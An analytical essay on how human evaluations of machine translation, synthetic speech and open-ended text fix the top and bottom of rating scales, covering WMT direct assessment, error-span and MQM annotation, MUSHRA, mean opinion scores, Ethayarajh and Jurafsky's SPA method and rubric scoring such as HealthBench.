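Whether annotators share a best and a worst outcome depends on what they are scoring. For any task, researchers can ask three questions:

1. For each input, is there an output that every annotator would put at the top of the scale?
2. Is there an output that every annotator would put at the bottom?
3. Does the gap between those two outputs matter equally to every annotator?

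If annotators agree on the best and worst outcomes, fixing the scores of both is enough to make the average of their ratings well defined. Whether the gap between those outcomes should count equally for every annotator is a question of fairness. For example, a lawyer who has to sign a translated contract may have more at stake in the translation than colleagues who only have to file it.

Human work is the obvious candidate for the top of the scale when a professional can do the same job as the machine, such as translating the same article or reading the same sentence aloud. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that machine translation might satisfy extremum equivalence. They argue that a sentence has few ideal translations, so researchers can show annotators a correct and an incorrect translation and fix the score of each.

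### A reference on the screen

Until 2016, annotators at WMT, the yearly translation competition, ranked several translations of the same sentence. That year the organisers also tried direct assessment. An annotator saw a professional's translation, called the reference, and one system's translation of the same sentence, then moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well the system's translation expressed the meaning of the reference. Direct assessment put the systems in much the same order as ranking did and also measured how good each one was, so the organisers made it the standard in 2017.

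Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that this procedure follows many of their recommendations, since it has a continuous scale and a reference of maximum utility. But they also recommend showing annotators a worst text, which WMT didn't do. To catch careless annotators, the organisers mixed unlabelled, deliberately damaged translations in with the real ones. A careful annotator had to score the damaged version lower than the original, but not by any set amount, so these texts didn't fix the bottom of the scale.

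The reference was at the top of the scale by definition, because no text can express the reference's meaning better than the reference itself. But if the source has "fifteen", the reference mistakenly has "fifty" and the system correctly outputs "fifteen", an annotator who follows the instructions has to take points off. She also has no way to report that she prefers the system's version.

### Error-span annotation

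*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human evaluations for 16 language pairs, with around twenty competing translations for each. For 14 of the pairs, the organisers used error-span annotation (ESA), in which annotators read a document beside its source, highlight each error in the translation and label it minor or major. They then score each segment, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100. The organisers expect these scores to be more robust than direct assessment alone because the annotators have just highlighted the errors.

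The standard instructions, which Zouhar and colleagues reprint, describe four points on the scale. A score of 0 means broken text or nonsense, 33 means substantial problems, 66 means small ones, and 100 means a translation that completely matches the source in meaning and style. The instructions give no example for either end of the scale.

### Counting errors

For the other two language pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, the organisers used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators mark each error and assign it a severity and a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, instead of giving a score. A formula then gives each error penalty points and adds them up.

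The best possible total is zero, which a translation gets if the annotator finds no errors to mark. This sets the same maximum for everyone without needing a perfect reference, and several different translations of a sentence can reach it. A translation gets no extra credit for any merit beyond being correct.

The 2025 results for English to Serbian show how much an error count can hide. A translation researcher reviewed nine translations of each of 40 documents, marking both errors and exceptionally idiomatic passages. GemTrans, a system from the middle of the official ranking, had the most such passages. They made up 5.7 percent of its words, compared with about 4.2 percent for the human translator, although GemTrans also had errors in 9.6 percent of its words. Fifteen of the translations had no errors, so an error count would rate them equally, even though only 11 of them had idiomatic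 passages. Kocmi and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their ESA scores, where fiction surprisingly did best. Annotators looking for errors may give a high score to a correct translation that has lost the author's voice.

The usual weights come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), by Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google. The penalty is 1 point for a minor error (0.1 if it only concerns punctuation), 5 for a major error, and 25 for text that doesn't translate the source at all. Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment, so 25 is also the highest total penalty a segment can get.

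If these numbers are treated as utilities, one certain minor error is exactly as bad as a one-in-five chance of a major error, or a one-in-25 chance of a useless segment. Nobody asked the annotators whether they would accept those gambles. The researchers tried several weights for major errors and chose 5 because it gave a stable ranking that still separated the systems. That is a sensible reason to choose a weight for measurement, but it doesn't show how much worse a major error is than a minor one for a reader.

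The choice can decide the winner:

| System | Major errors per segment | Minor errors per segment | Total if a major error costs 5 | Total if a major error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Y | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

X has the lower total and ranks higher if a major error adds 5 points, but Y ranks higher if it adds 10. In practice the weights may matter less than this example suggests, because systems that make more major errors often make more minor ones too. In the data from *Experts, Errors, and Context*, counting only the major errors gave almost the same ranking as the full score.

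Annotators using the same formula can also penalize the same error differently. If one labels an awkward phrase minor and another labels it major, the second penalty is five times as large. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that pairs of MQM annotators had an agreement of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. That was better than for methods that ask only for a score, but far below the 1 that would mean perfect agreement.

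### When systems beat the reference

WMT's organisers enter the human reference in the competition under the same conditions as the systems, so the results show whether annotators put it at the top. In 2025 they had a reference for 15 of the 16 language pairs, and it was in the leading group for only six. (The organisers' statistical tests could not clearly separate the translations in a leading group.) Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group for 14 of the 16. The table shows some of the ESA results.

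| Language pair | Human reference | Best system | Systems with a higher average than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 0 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 0 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 5 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 8 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 10 |

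No reference averaged 100 in any language. The lowest was the English-to-Maasai reference, which averaged 9.6, slightly below the best system's 9.8. Kocmi and colleagues describe translations into Maasai as largely unusable. Fixing that reference at 100 would make a text that annotators considered almost worthless the standard for the other translations.

The organisers suggest two reasons why the references may have scored poorly. WMT's translators are professionals, but nobody revises their work as thoroughly as a published novel or a sworn translation, so it contains mistakes. Annotators may also prefer another style or choice of words.

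Where the human reference had won, it did not always stay first when the same material was rated again. Zouhar and colleagues used the 2025 English-to-Japanese material in their experiment with new instructions and other translators. The human translation had won at WMT by more than three points, but in this experiment it came fifth out of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three or four side by side.

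If researchers had fixed the English-to-Russian reference at 100 and left 0 where it was, every average would be multiplied by 100/70.5. The reference would rise from 70.5 to 100, and Gemini from 83.4 to 118. If the rating form stopped at 100, annotators couldn't rate a text above the reference. The strongest systems, which matter most, would bunch together at the top, and their ranking would depend only on their worse texts.

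The reference can still help to fix the unit, because any two outcomes that all annotators rank in the same order will do, and presumably nobody prefers gibberish to a decent professional translation. But researchers then have to allow scores above 100, and without a true best outcome to cap the scale, one annotator's very high score for a single text can have a large effect on the average.

Each segment has its own human reference, and these references can differ in quality. If an excellent reference and a clumsy one both get 100, the 100 points cover a smaller range of quality in the segment with the clumsy reference, so a slight improvement there counts for more than it should. Using a single pair of anchors for all segments would avoid this problem.

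### References that people and machines write together

For most segments in the 2025 test, at least one translation scored between 90 and 100, but even the best system in each language often scored below 90. So a nearly perfect translation usually existed, but no single translator or system reliably produced it. This suggests building the top anchor separately for each segment by correcting the best available translation.

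For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) encouraged its translators to start from a machine translation and correct it (post-editing). It announced that many language pairs would have no human reference and that annotators would see several translations of the same text together. In describing a companion task, WMT also says that any references will be post-edited machine translations or versions that software has selected and reviewed.

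The official human results are due at the conference in Budapest in autumn 2026. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives an early indication, using an automatic measure of translation quality. The measure ranked the post-edited human translation first or second in every language pair that included one, with an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for human translations written from scratch. The paper cautions that only human judgements can show whether high scores reflect better translations or just more polished text. If annotators agree with the measure, post-editing would make a better top anchor than the traditional reference. It would be a less independent anchor, though, because a text that began as one system's output may resemble that system's other translations and make them look good.

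### Crowdworkers and professional translators

A reference translation can also score below a machine translation because annotators miss the machine's errors. For years crowdworkers supplied many of WMT's scores, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write that WMT hires translators. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, professional translators marked errors in translations from WMT's 2020 competition, where WMT's own annotators had ranked some systems above professional translations. By error count, all the human translations ranked above all the systems.

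*Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) reports scores for human and machine translations on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). For English to German, three human versions averaged 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 penalty points per segment, and the best system averaged 2.02. For Chinese to English, two human versions averaged 3.43 and 3.62, and the best system averaged 5.03. The 1.6-point gap between the best human version and the best system in Chinese to English is about one extra major error in every three segments. Every human version contained errors, so a scale that has "no errors" as its top sets a higher standard than one that has the human reference as its top.

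The annotators' skill seems to have mattered more than the method. Freitag and colleagues also had professionals give each segment a single score without marking errors, and the resulting ranking mostly agreed with the one from error counts. They argue that marking errors is still better at separating close systems. Two Chinese-to-English systems, for example, differed by only 0.04 when professionals gave scores and by 0.19 when they marked errors. But the scores ran from 0 to 6 and the penalties from 0 to 25, so the gaps were 0.7 and 0.8 percent of their scales. To show that one method separates systems better, we would have to compare each gap with the random error of its method.

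The 2025 results appear to fit the same pattern. For six of the fifteen language pairs with a reference, the organisers recruited annotators mainly among professional translators, and the reference was in the leading group for five of those pairs. The annotators for the other nine were bilingual people from a paid crowd or a mix of linguists, researchers and students, and the reference was in the leading group for only one. This may mean that professionals notice errors that others miss, or that they value what other professionals do.

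It could also have little to do with the annotators. Icelandic and Estonian, where professionals ranked the human reference first, are small languages that most systems translate badly. Professionals also scored English to Chinese, where ten systems had a higher average than the reference. Having both the crowd and the professionals score the same translations would settle the question better than comparing languages.

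### Is there an agreed worst translation?

A system can score near the bottom of the scale, which is meant for nonsense, by writing good text in the wrong variety of a language. For English to Egyptian Arabic, many systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in newspapers across the Arab world. Several of them averaged below 4 on the scale from 0 to 100, while the human reference averaged 78.5. Many Egyptians can read standard Arabic, so the texts may have conveyed their meaning well. Annotators who scored them close to nonsense were probably grading whether the system had done what it was asked to do.

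The Serbian annotators dealt less consistently with a similar failure. WMT had asked for Cyrillic, but some systems wrote in the Latin alphabet, which Serbian also uses. Most readers switch between the two easily. Annotators sometimes marked every word of such a text as an error and ignored the actual mistakes, and their scores ranged from 90 down to 10. Depending on how one interprets the task, the wrong alphabet is a small nuisance or makes the text unusable.

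Researchers can settle such cases with a rule. For their new method, Zouhar and colleagues instruct annotators to give 0 to a translation in the wrong language. This makes scores more consistent, but some annotators who apply the rule are no longer reporting their preferences. Someone who would rather have a text in a language she half understands than a page of nonsense has to give both a 0. That does no harm if the score is a judgement of whether the translation fulfils its brief, but if it is supposed to predict which system people would rather use, the rule hides a difference that matters to them.

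Correlations between annotators don't show whether they agree about the bottom of the scale. In 2025 the correlations ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.17 for Maasai, on texts that all of a language's annotators had scored. The Arabic systems scored from nearly 0 to nearly 80, and two people easily agree on the order of texts that differ that much. The Japanese systems all scored between 67 and 90, and the correlation was only 0.28. Part of the difference in correlation may therefore come from how far apart the systems were, rather than from how similarly the annotators used the scale.

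### The gap can differ from one sentence to the next

Translation comes closer than most tasks to having a shared top and bottom for each input, if we define the top as a text with nothing to correct. But the size of the gap between top and bottom can differ from person to person and, for the same person, from input to input.

Suppose a translation test contains an instruction for taking a medicine and a joke. For each, researchers score the worst translation 0 and a perfect one 100. System X scores 100 on the instruction and 40 on the joke, and system Y scores 80 and 90. Y wins with an average of 85 to X's 70. But a patient may care ten times as much about the difference between 0 and 100 on the instruction as on the joke. If we give the instruction ten times the weight, X wins with an average of about 95 to Y's 81.

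This can happen even with one annotator. Fixing the ends separately for each input puts the joke and the medicine on separate scales. Somebody still has to decide how much one is worth compared with the other, as with the kitchen and the location of a flat.

WMT's main average counts every segment equally. That is reasonable for comparing the general ability of systems, but a hospital choosing one should weight errors by how much they would harm its patients.

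### MUSHRA, a listening test with a hidden original

Engineers who test audio equipment use much more precise anchors than a translator's reference. The best-known procedure is MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". It is set out in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), published by the ITU, a United Nations agency that sets international telecommunications standards. Engineers designed MUSHRA for systems that compress sound, for example to stream music over a slow connection, and speech researchers have adopted it for synthetic voices.

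The procedure has five steps:

1. In a training session, listeners hear the full range of faults and all the clips they will meet in the test.
2. In each trial, they can play the original recording, labelled as the reference, as often as they like. It should last about ten seconds.
3. They also hear a set of unlabelled clips and can switch between them at will. The set contains each system's version, an exact copy of the original, and two deliberately degraded copies.
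4. They score every unlabelled clip from 0 to 100, on a scale with five equal bands labelled from "bad" to "excellent".
5. Afterwards, the researchers remove the scores of unreliable listeners and compare the systems, preferably by their medians.

Engineers make the degraded copies, called anchors, by filtering out high frequencies. The low anchor keeps only sound below 3.5 kilohertz, so it sounds muffled, like an old telephone line. The middle anchor keeps sound below 7 kilohertz. Any laboratory can reproduce both anchors exactly. In a test of eight systems, a listener scores 11 clips: one from each system, the hidden original and the two anchors.

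Of those three extra clips, only the hidden original has a more or less fixed score. Listeners are usually told in advance that at least one clip has to get 100, because the original is among them. The standard enforces this by excluding anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 in more than 15 percent of the trials. It also excludes listeners who often score the middle anchor above 90. No rule gives either anchor a particular score, and listeners don't have to call the worst clip "bad".

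MUSHRA therefore fixes the top of the scale but lets the size of a unit vary between listeners. Suppose two listeners both give the original 100. The first gives the low anchor 20 and a system's clip 60, and the second gives them 50 and 75. Both put the clip halfway between the low anchor and the original, but their raw scores for it differ by 15 points. Researchers could remove this difference by rescaling each listener's scores so that the low anchor is 0 and the original stays at 100.

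The standard doesn't include this step, and it warns against using additional anchors to rescale results from different tests. One reason for caution is that the same filter damages some sounds much more than others. It ruins a cymbal, whose sound is mostly at high frequencies, but leaves a deep voice quite intelligible. Listeners also differ in which faults bother them, as the standard notes. Someone who hates metallic noise but doesn't mind muffled sound may rate a noisy system below the low anchor, so the anchor isn't every listener's worst outcome. The standard recommends anchors that resemble the faults of the systems in the test.

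The case for putting the original at the top of the scale is much stronger here than it is for a reference translation. Under the standard, listeners judge "any and all detected differences" from the original, so every audible change counts against a system. A listener who rates the compressed version higher because she enjoys it more has misunderstood the task.

### How the other clips change a mean opinion score

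Researchers who evaluate synthetic speech more often use the mean opinion score, or MOS. Listeners rate each clip from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings. The usual test has no labelled reference or required anchor, so listeners decide for themselves what deserves a 5.

Listeners' ratings of a clip depend on what else they hear. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, explain that listeners tend to use the whole scale however much or little the clips vary in quality, which is called range-equalizing bias. To measure it, Cooper and Yamagishi ran a series of listening tests with fewer and fewer systems, each time keeping only the higher-quality ones.

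Suppose three good voices score 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8 in a test that also includes several poor ones. In a new test with only these three, the bias may lead listeners to spread them out and give them 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The voices and their ranking are the same, but each 0.2-point difference has grown to a full point. Anyone comparing the two tests would conclude that the third voice had become much worse. A company could also raise its system's score by testing it next to bad ones.

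Range-equalizing bias amounts to an informal version of relative utilitarianism, because each listener stretches her scale to fit the best and worst clips she has heard. Arrow's objection about options that nobody wants therefore applies here too.

Including the same original and the same low anchor in every test should reduce the problem, because the clips then always cover at least the range between those two. The ITU standard includes anchors partly for this reason, to enable "stable use" of the scale. Anchors can't remove the problem entirely, because listeners don't have to give the low anchor any particular score. Letting annotators compare outputs may also help. In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, annotators scored a translation only about half a point lower on average, out of 100, when a stronger translation appeared on the same screen.

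### Synthetic voices that listeners prefer to a human recording

One way to fix the top of the scale is to include human speech in the test. *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) proposes this for mean opinion scores and says natural speech should receive a 5 on every question. It also notes that some people will simply dislike a particular voice.

Human recordings no longer always get the highest ratings. In 2023, Yinghao Aaron Li and colleagues reported that native English speakers slightly preferred their system, StyleTTS 2, to the audiobook recordings of one woman that it had learned from. Listeners rated the system and the recordings about equally on another collection with many speakers. The researchers suggested that the audiobook clips sounded odd because they were fragments of a longer story. A narrator reads a sentence to fit the one before it, and listeners who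 don't hear the earlier sentence may find her emphasis unnatural.

If this explanation is right, the recording was an excellent reading of the chapter but not the best reading of the isolated sentence. Listeners might again rate the human higher in a test of longer passages. They could also prefer the machine for other reasons, such as cleaner sound or a more pleasant voice. A synthetic voice doesn't have to reproduce a particular recording, so a listener who prefers the machine in this task hasn't misunderstood anything.

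She would still count as unreliable under MUSHRA. Suppose 20 listeners compare a synthetic voice with a human recording, which is the reference. Twelve give the recording 100 and the synthetic voice 90. The other eight prefer the synthetic voice and give it 100 and the recording 80.

| Listeners included | Human recording | Synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 92 | 94 |
| The 12 who pass the check on the hidden reference | 100 | 90 |

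The synthetic voice has the higher average when all 20 listeners are counted. But if the eight listeners score the human voice below 90 in enough trials, the standard excludes them, and the human voice wins by 10 points. The exclusions would make it look as if everyone agreed on the top of the scale. Even the listeners who stay in the test can't score a system above the reference, because they have to give the reference 100.

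According to the standard, MUSHRA is meant for audio of middling quality, and its results may be invalid if most scores fall between 80 and 100. The best synthetic voices are likely to score in that range. For cases where comparison with a reference is inappropriate or impossible, ITU (2019) describes a different method, in which listeners compare several clips without a given reference. This lets listeners prefer the machine, but the method lacks the one score that MUSHRA fixes.

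Researchers could keep the human recording as an anchor without calling it the best. Almost everyone prefers a clean recording to a muffled copy of it, so they could fix the muffled copy at 20 and the clean one at 60, leaving room above for voices that listeners like better. Every listener's scale would then nominally have the same unit, but a listener with high-frequency hearing loss barely notices the muffling. If she originally scored the two copies 10 points apart and someone else scored them 60 points apart, rescaling would multiply her scores by 4 and the other listener's by two thirds. Each point of difference in her original scores, including differences due to rhythm or accent, would therefore count six times as much in the average as the other listener's. The ITU standard specifies listeners with normal hearing, which prevents the worst cases, but many of the people who will use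 a synthetic voice don't have normal hearing.

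## Open-ended text, where annotators share no best answer

Researchers can at least propose a translation that everyone should rate highest, but a prompt for a story about a lighthouse keeper has no correct answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that researchers can't average different people's ratings of stories or casual conversation, because the good outputs are too diverse.

A task can have many best answers and still have a shared best outcome, as long as all annotators have at least one top answer in common. A theorem may have a hundred correct proofs, and if every annotator gives all of them full marks, any one can serve as the shared best outcome. The same would be true of stories if every annotator's favourites included the same story. When their favourites don't overlap, there is no shared best outcome. A reader who loves ghost stories and a reader who wants comedy may each find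 the other's favourite middling, so neither story can be set at 100 for both.

Annotators may also disagree about how much better their favourite text is than the others. Suppose researchers set the scale with two texts that everyone ranks in the same order, such as a page of gibberish at 0 and a competent but dull story at 50. One annotator's favourite may then score 100 and another's 500, and the second annotator will outweigh the first in most averages.

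### How far readers agree about stories

For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length before answering and one from a model without that training. The students chose which story was more authentic, empathetic, engaging, emotionally provoking and complex, and which they preferred overall. On overall preference, two students agreed 51.9 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips. One student preferred the reasoning model's story in 80 percent of the pairs, and another in 36.7 percent.

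The researchers attribute this to differences in taste. For example, two students' overall choices depended more on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave weight to most of the five qualities. For six of the seven students, at least one quality correlated closely with the overall choice, which the researchers say would not happen if the students had answered at random.

I doubt that different weights explain most of the disagreement. The students agreed barely more often about the separate qualities, from 52.1 percent for complexity to 59.2 percent for empathy. If they had differed only in weights, they would have agreed about which story was more complex. Each student's consistency is weak evidence too, because someone who picked a story at random and then credited it with empathy and engagement would look just as consistent. The form didn't allow ties, so indifferent students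 had to pick a story. Showing students some of the pairs again a few weeks later would better separate taste from guesswork.

Readers can agree about stories. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three annotators compared stories by the researchers' new system with stories by a baseline, and each pair of annotators agreed on 77 to 85 percent of their overall preferences. They may have agreed more than the seven students did because the students compared closely matched models. An earlier study with the same five qualities included much weaker models, and its averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.60 (1 would be perfect), against about 0.27 for an average of five readers in the newer study. If that is the reason, readers share a rough idea of what makes a story bad, but their agreement disappears near the top of the scale, where the strongest systems compete.

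The problem remains even when the questions are more precise. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) asked annotators about the structure of stories, and they still formed "differing yet valid interpretations" of the same text. Some thought a story began in a settled state, while others thought it began with that state already disturbed. Each filled the gaps in the text with their own assumptions.

### Chat replies and contested questions

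*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 requests with no single right answer that people had sent to a chatbot, such as "Write a metaphor about time". In a sample of replies and pairs of replies, 25 people judged each item. Annotators split almost evenly on some pairs. *DIVERGE* (2026) used 1,500 of the rated replies and measured the agreement between two annotators at 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between one annotator and the average of all of them was 0.61.

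An even split can mean that half the annotators strongly prefer one reply and half the other, or that none of them has a preference. The second is plausible here, because Jiang and colleagues also found that models give very similar replies. When they had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time, most of the 1,250 compared time to a river. People choosing between two river metaphors may pick at random, which would also produce an even split.

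*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) argues that an overall rating of a reply to a subjective request is "ill-defined" and bound to be arbitrary. That seems too strong, since a person can have a definite preference between two poems. But the paper rightly points out that researchers often filter out careless annotators by looking for people who disagree with the rest, which on open-ended requests also removes honest people with unusual tastes.

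Contested moral and political questions are harder still, because one annotator's best answer can be another's worst. Suppose a user asks whether voting should be compulsory, and a system argues that it should. A supporter rates the answer 100 and an opponent rates it 0. Making the argument more persuasive doesn't help, because that pleases the supporter and annoys the opponent. The answer averages 67 with two supporters and one opponent, and 33 with one supporter and two opponents, so the score mostly reflects how many supporters are on the panel. The worst answer is also in doubt, because someone may rate a persuasive case for a cruel policy below gibberish on the grounds that gibberish persuades nobody.

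When annotators disagree about which system is better, researchers need more annotators, not more outputs per annotator, to learn what a population prefers. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, three annotators scored so many outputs that, for those three people, the differences between systems were far too large to be chance. But when treated as a sample from a larger population, the same three people gave no evidence of any difference (p = 0.76), because they disagreed about the systems by more than the systems' averages differed.

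### System-level probabilistic assessment

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky designed their own method for open-ended text, which they call system-level probabilistic assessment (SPA). Instead of combining scores for single texts, it asks each annotator for an opinion about the systems themselves:

1. Researchers recruit many different people who resemble the population of interest.
2. They draw a few prompts and show each annotator one output per prompt from each system, preferably for the same prompts.
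3. The annotator reads everything and states, from 0 to 100 percent, the chance that system X is better than system Y.
4. As an optional check, she also states the chance that Y is better than X. Researchers drop her answers if the two add up to more than 110 percent.
5. Researchers average the stated chances and test whether the result differs from 50 percent by more than chance would explain.

In the third step, each annotator decides how to weigh a system's good and bad texts. One may judge the system by its typical story and another by its worst, so that a single insult can ruin it for her. SPA therefore doesn't need the axioms behind expected utility. It also doesn't need annotators to share a best story, but it does assume that errors in the stated chances cancel out on average, and that an annotator's chances for X and for Y add up to 100 percent.

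### The GPT-3 experiment

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried SPA in 2022 on four sizes of GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model. From smallest to largest, the sizes were ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Ninety crowdworkers each read five stories for each of five prompts, one by each model and one by a person, without knowing who wrote which. They answered five questions about how likely one writer was to be better than another, then rated one story by each writer from 1 to 5.

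The researchers expected annotators to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer human writers to ada, and to have no preference between human writers and davinci. The brackets in the table give the strictest significance level that a result met after correcting for multiple comparisons. A lower level means stronger evidence.

| First and second writer | Expected to be better | Average stated chance that the first is better | Rating of the first minus rating of the second |
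|---|---|---|---|
| ada, human | human | 42.0% (0.10) | −0.822 (0.01) |
| babbage, ada | babbage | 68.8% (0.01) | +0.644 (0.01) |
| curie, babbage | curie | 63.0% (0.01) | +0.322 (not significant) |
| davinci, curie | davinci | 57.5% (0.01) | +0.244 (not significant) |
| human, davinci | neither | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.389 (0.10) |

SPA gave all five expected results and the ratings gave two. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take this as evidence that five-point ratings distort people's preferences.

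The margin depends heavily on the threshold of 0.10. At the more common 0.05, SPA no longer shows a preference for human stories over ada's. The ratings no longer show a preference for davinci over human writers, which counts as a success for the ratings, and the score becomes four to three. The ratings also pointed in the expected direction in all four comparisons where the researchers expected a winner, but two of the differences were too uncertain to be significant.

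No one independently checked the expected preferences either. The researchers plausibly assumed that readers prefer a larger model's stories. Their assumption that readers are indifferent between davinci's stories and human ones is weaker. It came from a 2021 study in which people couldn't tell the two apart, but people who can't tell a French wine from an Italian one may still prefer one of them. The researchers also shortened the human stories so that none was longer than the longest machine-written story for the same prompt. This may have cut off the endings of some human stories, so annotators could reasonably have preferred davinci's.

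### Why the ratings did worse

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that a shortage of data can't explain the two non-significant results. They calculate that all their tests had a statistical power close to 1, even at the strict level of 0.001. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size, and they used the sizes they had observed. But power calculated this way can't be close to 1 for a non-significant result, so the claim about power and the two non-significant results can't both be right. A result that only just reaches the 0.05 level has a power of about 50 percent at that level and about 9 percent at 0.001. Correcting for several comparisons makes significance harder to reach, but not by enough to explain the discrepancy.

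A simpler explanation is that the two methods used different amounts of information. Annotators based each stated chance on five stories per writer but each rating on only one. A good writer's first story may be weak, and the rating would then reflect only that story. The researchers limited the ratings to one story per writer because they wanted the same number of answers for both methods and thought 25 ratings were too many to ask for. A fairer test would have each annotator rate all five stories by each writer, then compare her average ratings with her stated chances.

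The wording of the questions may also have favoured SPA. In all three comparisons between model sizes, the larger model came first in the question. In a second experiment, on images, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found that some people give high probabilities whichever option comes first. Someone might say 70 percent for X over Y and also 70 percent for Y over X. The story experiment had no check for this, whereas the image experiment asked both ways and removed such people, which together with the other exclusions left 29 of 60 annotators.

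One oddity in the table fits this suspicion. Annotators gave human writers only a 58 percent chance against ada and gave babbage 68.8 percent, though human writers should have had the higher figure if they were about as good as davinci. The question about human writers named ada first, while the question about babbage named babbage first. If annotators added six points to whichever writer came first, the corrected figures would be 64 percent for human writers and 62.8 percent for babbage, which is the expected order. Davinci's chance against curie would fall from 57.5 to 51.5 percent. The data don't show whether annotators did this, but naming the writers in random order would have ruled it out.

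The instructions had another flaw, which affected both methods. They warned annotators that the researchers might refuse work that was "unusually different" from other people's. This gave workers who wanted to be paid a reason to guess the majority's taste instead of reporting their own.

### What a stated probability measures

An annotator who knew everything about her own preference and about both systems would answer 0, 50 or 100 percent. An answer of 70 percent therefore means she is unsure, either because she has seen too little or because the systems are so close that it is hard to tell which she likes better. She would answer 100 percent for a tiny difference she is certain of, but might answer only 70 for a huge one she suspects.

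This makes the result depend on how much annotators read. In the earlier example, annotators A and B slightly prefer system X, and C strongly prefers Y. After five stories from each system, A and B may have only a faint impression and say 55 percent for X, while C is already nearly sure and says 5. The average is about 38 percent, so Y wins. After five hundred stories, all three are certain. A and B say 100, C says 0, and X wins with an average of 67 percent, although nobody's preferences have changed.

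With enough reading, SPA therefore turns into a majority vote, which ignores how strongly people feel and can produce a cycle among three systems. With less reading, strong preferences count for more because people notice them sooner. In the image experiment, annotators compared pictures that the image generator DALL-E had made from normal descriptions with pictures it had made from descriptions whose words were in scrambled order. As they saw more examples, they became more certain and their answers moved further from 50 percent, but going from four to eight added less than going from two to four. With a single example, though, they were surprisingly sure. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think people who see only one example fail to imagine how much a system's pictures vary, and advise showing at least four.

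They also argue that stated chances are comparable between people because they all lie between 0 and 1. The ends of this scale do mean the same thing to everyone, since they stand for certainty. But stated chances only let us compare confidence, and people differ in how readily they claim it. If a bold annotator says 90 percent where a cautious one with the same evidence says 60, her answer is four times as far from 50 and has four times the effect on the average.

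Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that SPA doesn't measure the size of a preference. A company may learn that people almost certainly prefer its new system and still not know whether the improvement is worth the cost of switching. Researchers seem to have made little use of SPA since. The seven students and three annotators in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, for example, chose between individual stories rather than whole systems.

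### Answers that a program can check

Some open-ended tasks have a best and a worst outcome once someone defines success. A mathematics problem may be solved in many ways, but if only the final answer counts, a program can compare it with the known answer. A program can also run tests on code. Each output gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the average is the system's success rate.

Scoring answers only as correct or incorrect satisfies extremum equivalence in the simplest way, with no intermediate outcomes for people to disagree about. Everyone who prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one has the same utility function once the two scores are fixed, so researchers don't need a panel of annotators.

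The agreement holds only if people care about nothing except passing. Programmers also want code they can read and change, and they may disagree about which of two correct programs is better. A program that stops with an error message is less harmful than one that quietly deletes a customer's records, but both score 0. The check can also be wrong, as when a program passes every test but fails on a case the tests leave out.

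### Scoring by rubric

Few questions in medicine or law have one checkable answer, but experts can write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, which uses rubrics to test medical answers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, HealthBench's conversations cover laypeople and clinicians, several languages and many medical specialties, and its rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. A language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

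Physicians gave every criterion between −10 and +10 points. An answer earns the points of all the criteria it meets, including the negative ones, and its score is this total divided by the largest total possible. Suppose a 55-year-old with a worn and torn knee cartilage asks whether to have surgery. The following rubric is invented, and two physicians have assigned the points independently:

| Criterion | Points, first physician | Points, second physician | Answer X meets it | Answer Y meets it |
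|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that exercise helps most such patients about as much as surgery | 8 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Explains the risks of surgery | 5 | 8 | yes | no |
| Asks what the patient wants to be able to do | 4 | 2 | no | yes |
| Avoids unexplained medical terms | 3 | 2 | no | yes |
| Promises that surgery will end the pain | −6 | −6 | no | no |
| Score with the first physician's points | | | 13/20 = 65% | 15/20 = 75% |
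| Score with the second physician's points | | | 16/20 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |

An answer that meets all four positive criteria but also makes the false promise gets 14 points out of 20, or 70 percent with either set of points. An answer that makes the promise and meets none of the positive criteria gets −30 percent.

The rubric gives everyone the same 0 and 100. It also fixes every score in between, whereas shared anchors alone let each annotator choose those scores. Two physicians who agree on every yes and no in the table can still disagree about whether X or Y is better, because one cares more about risks and the other about talking to the patient. HealthBench has one set of points for each conversation, so the score doesn't reflect this disagreement.

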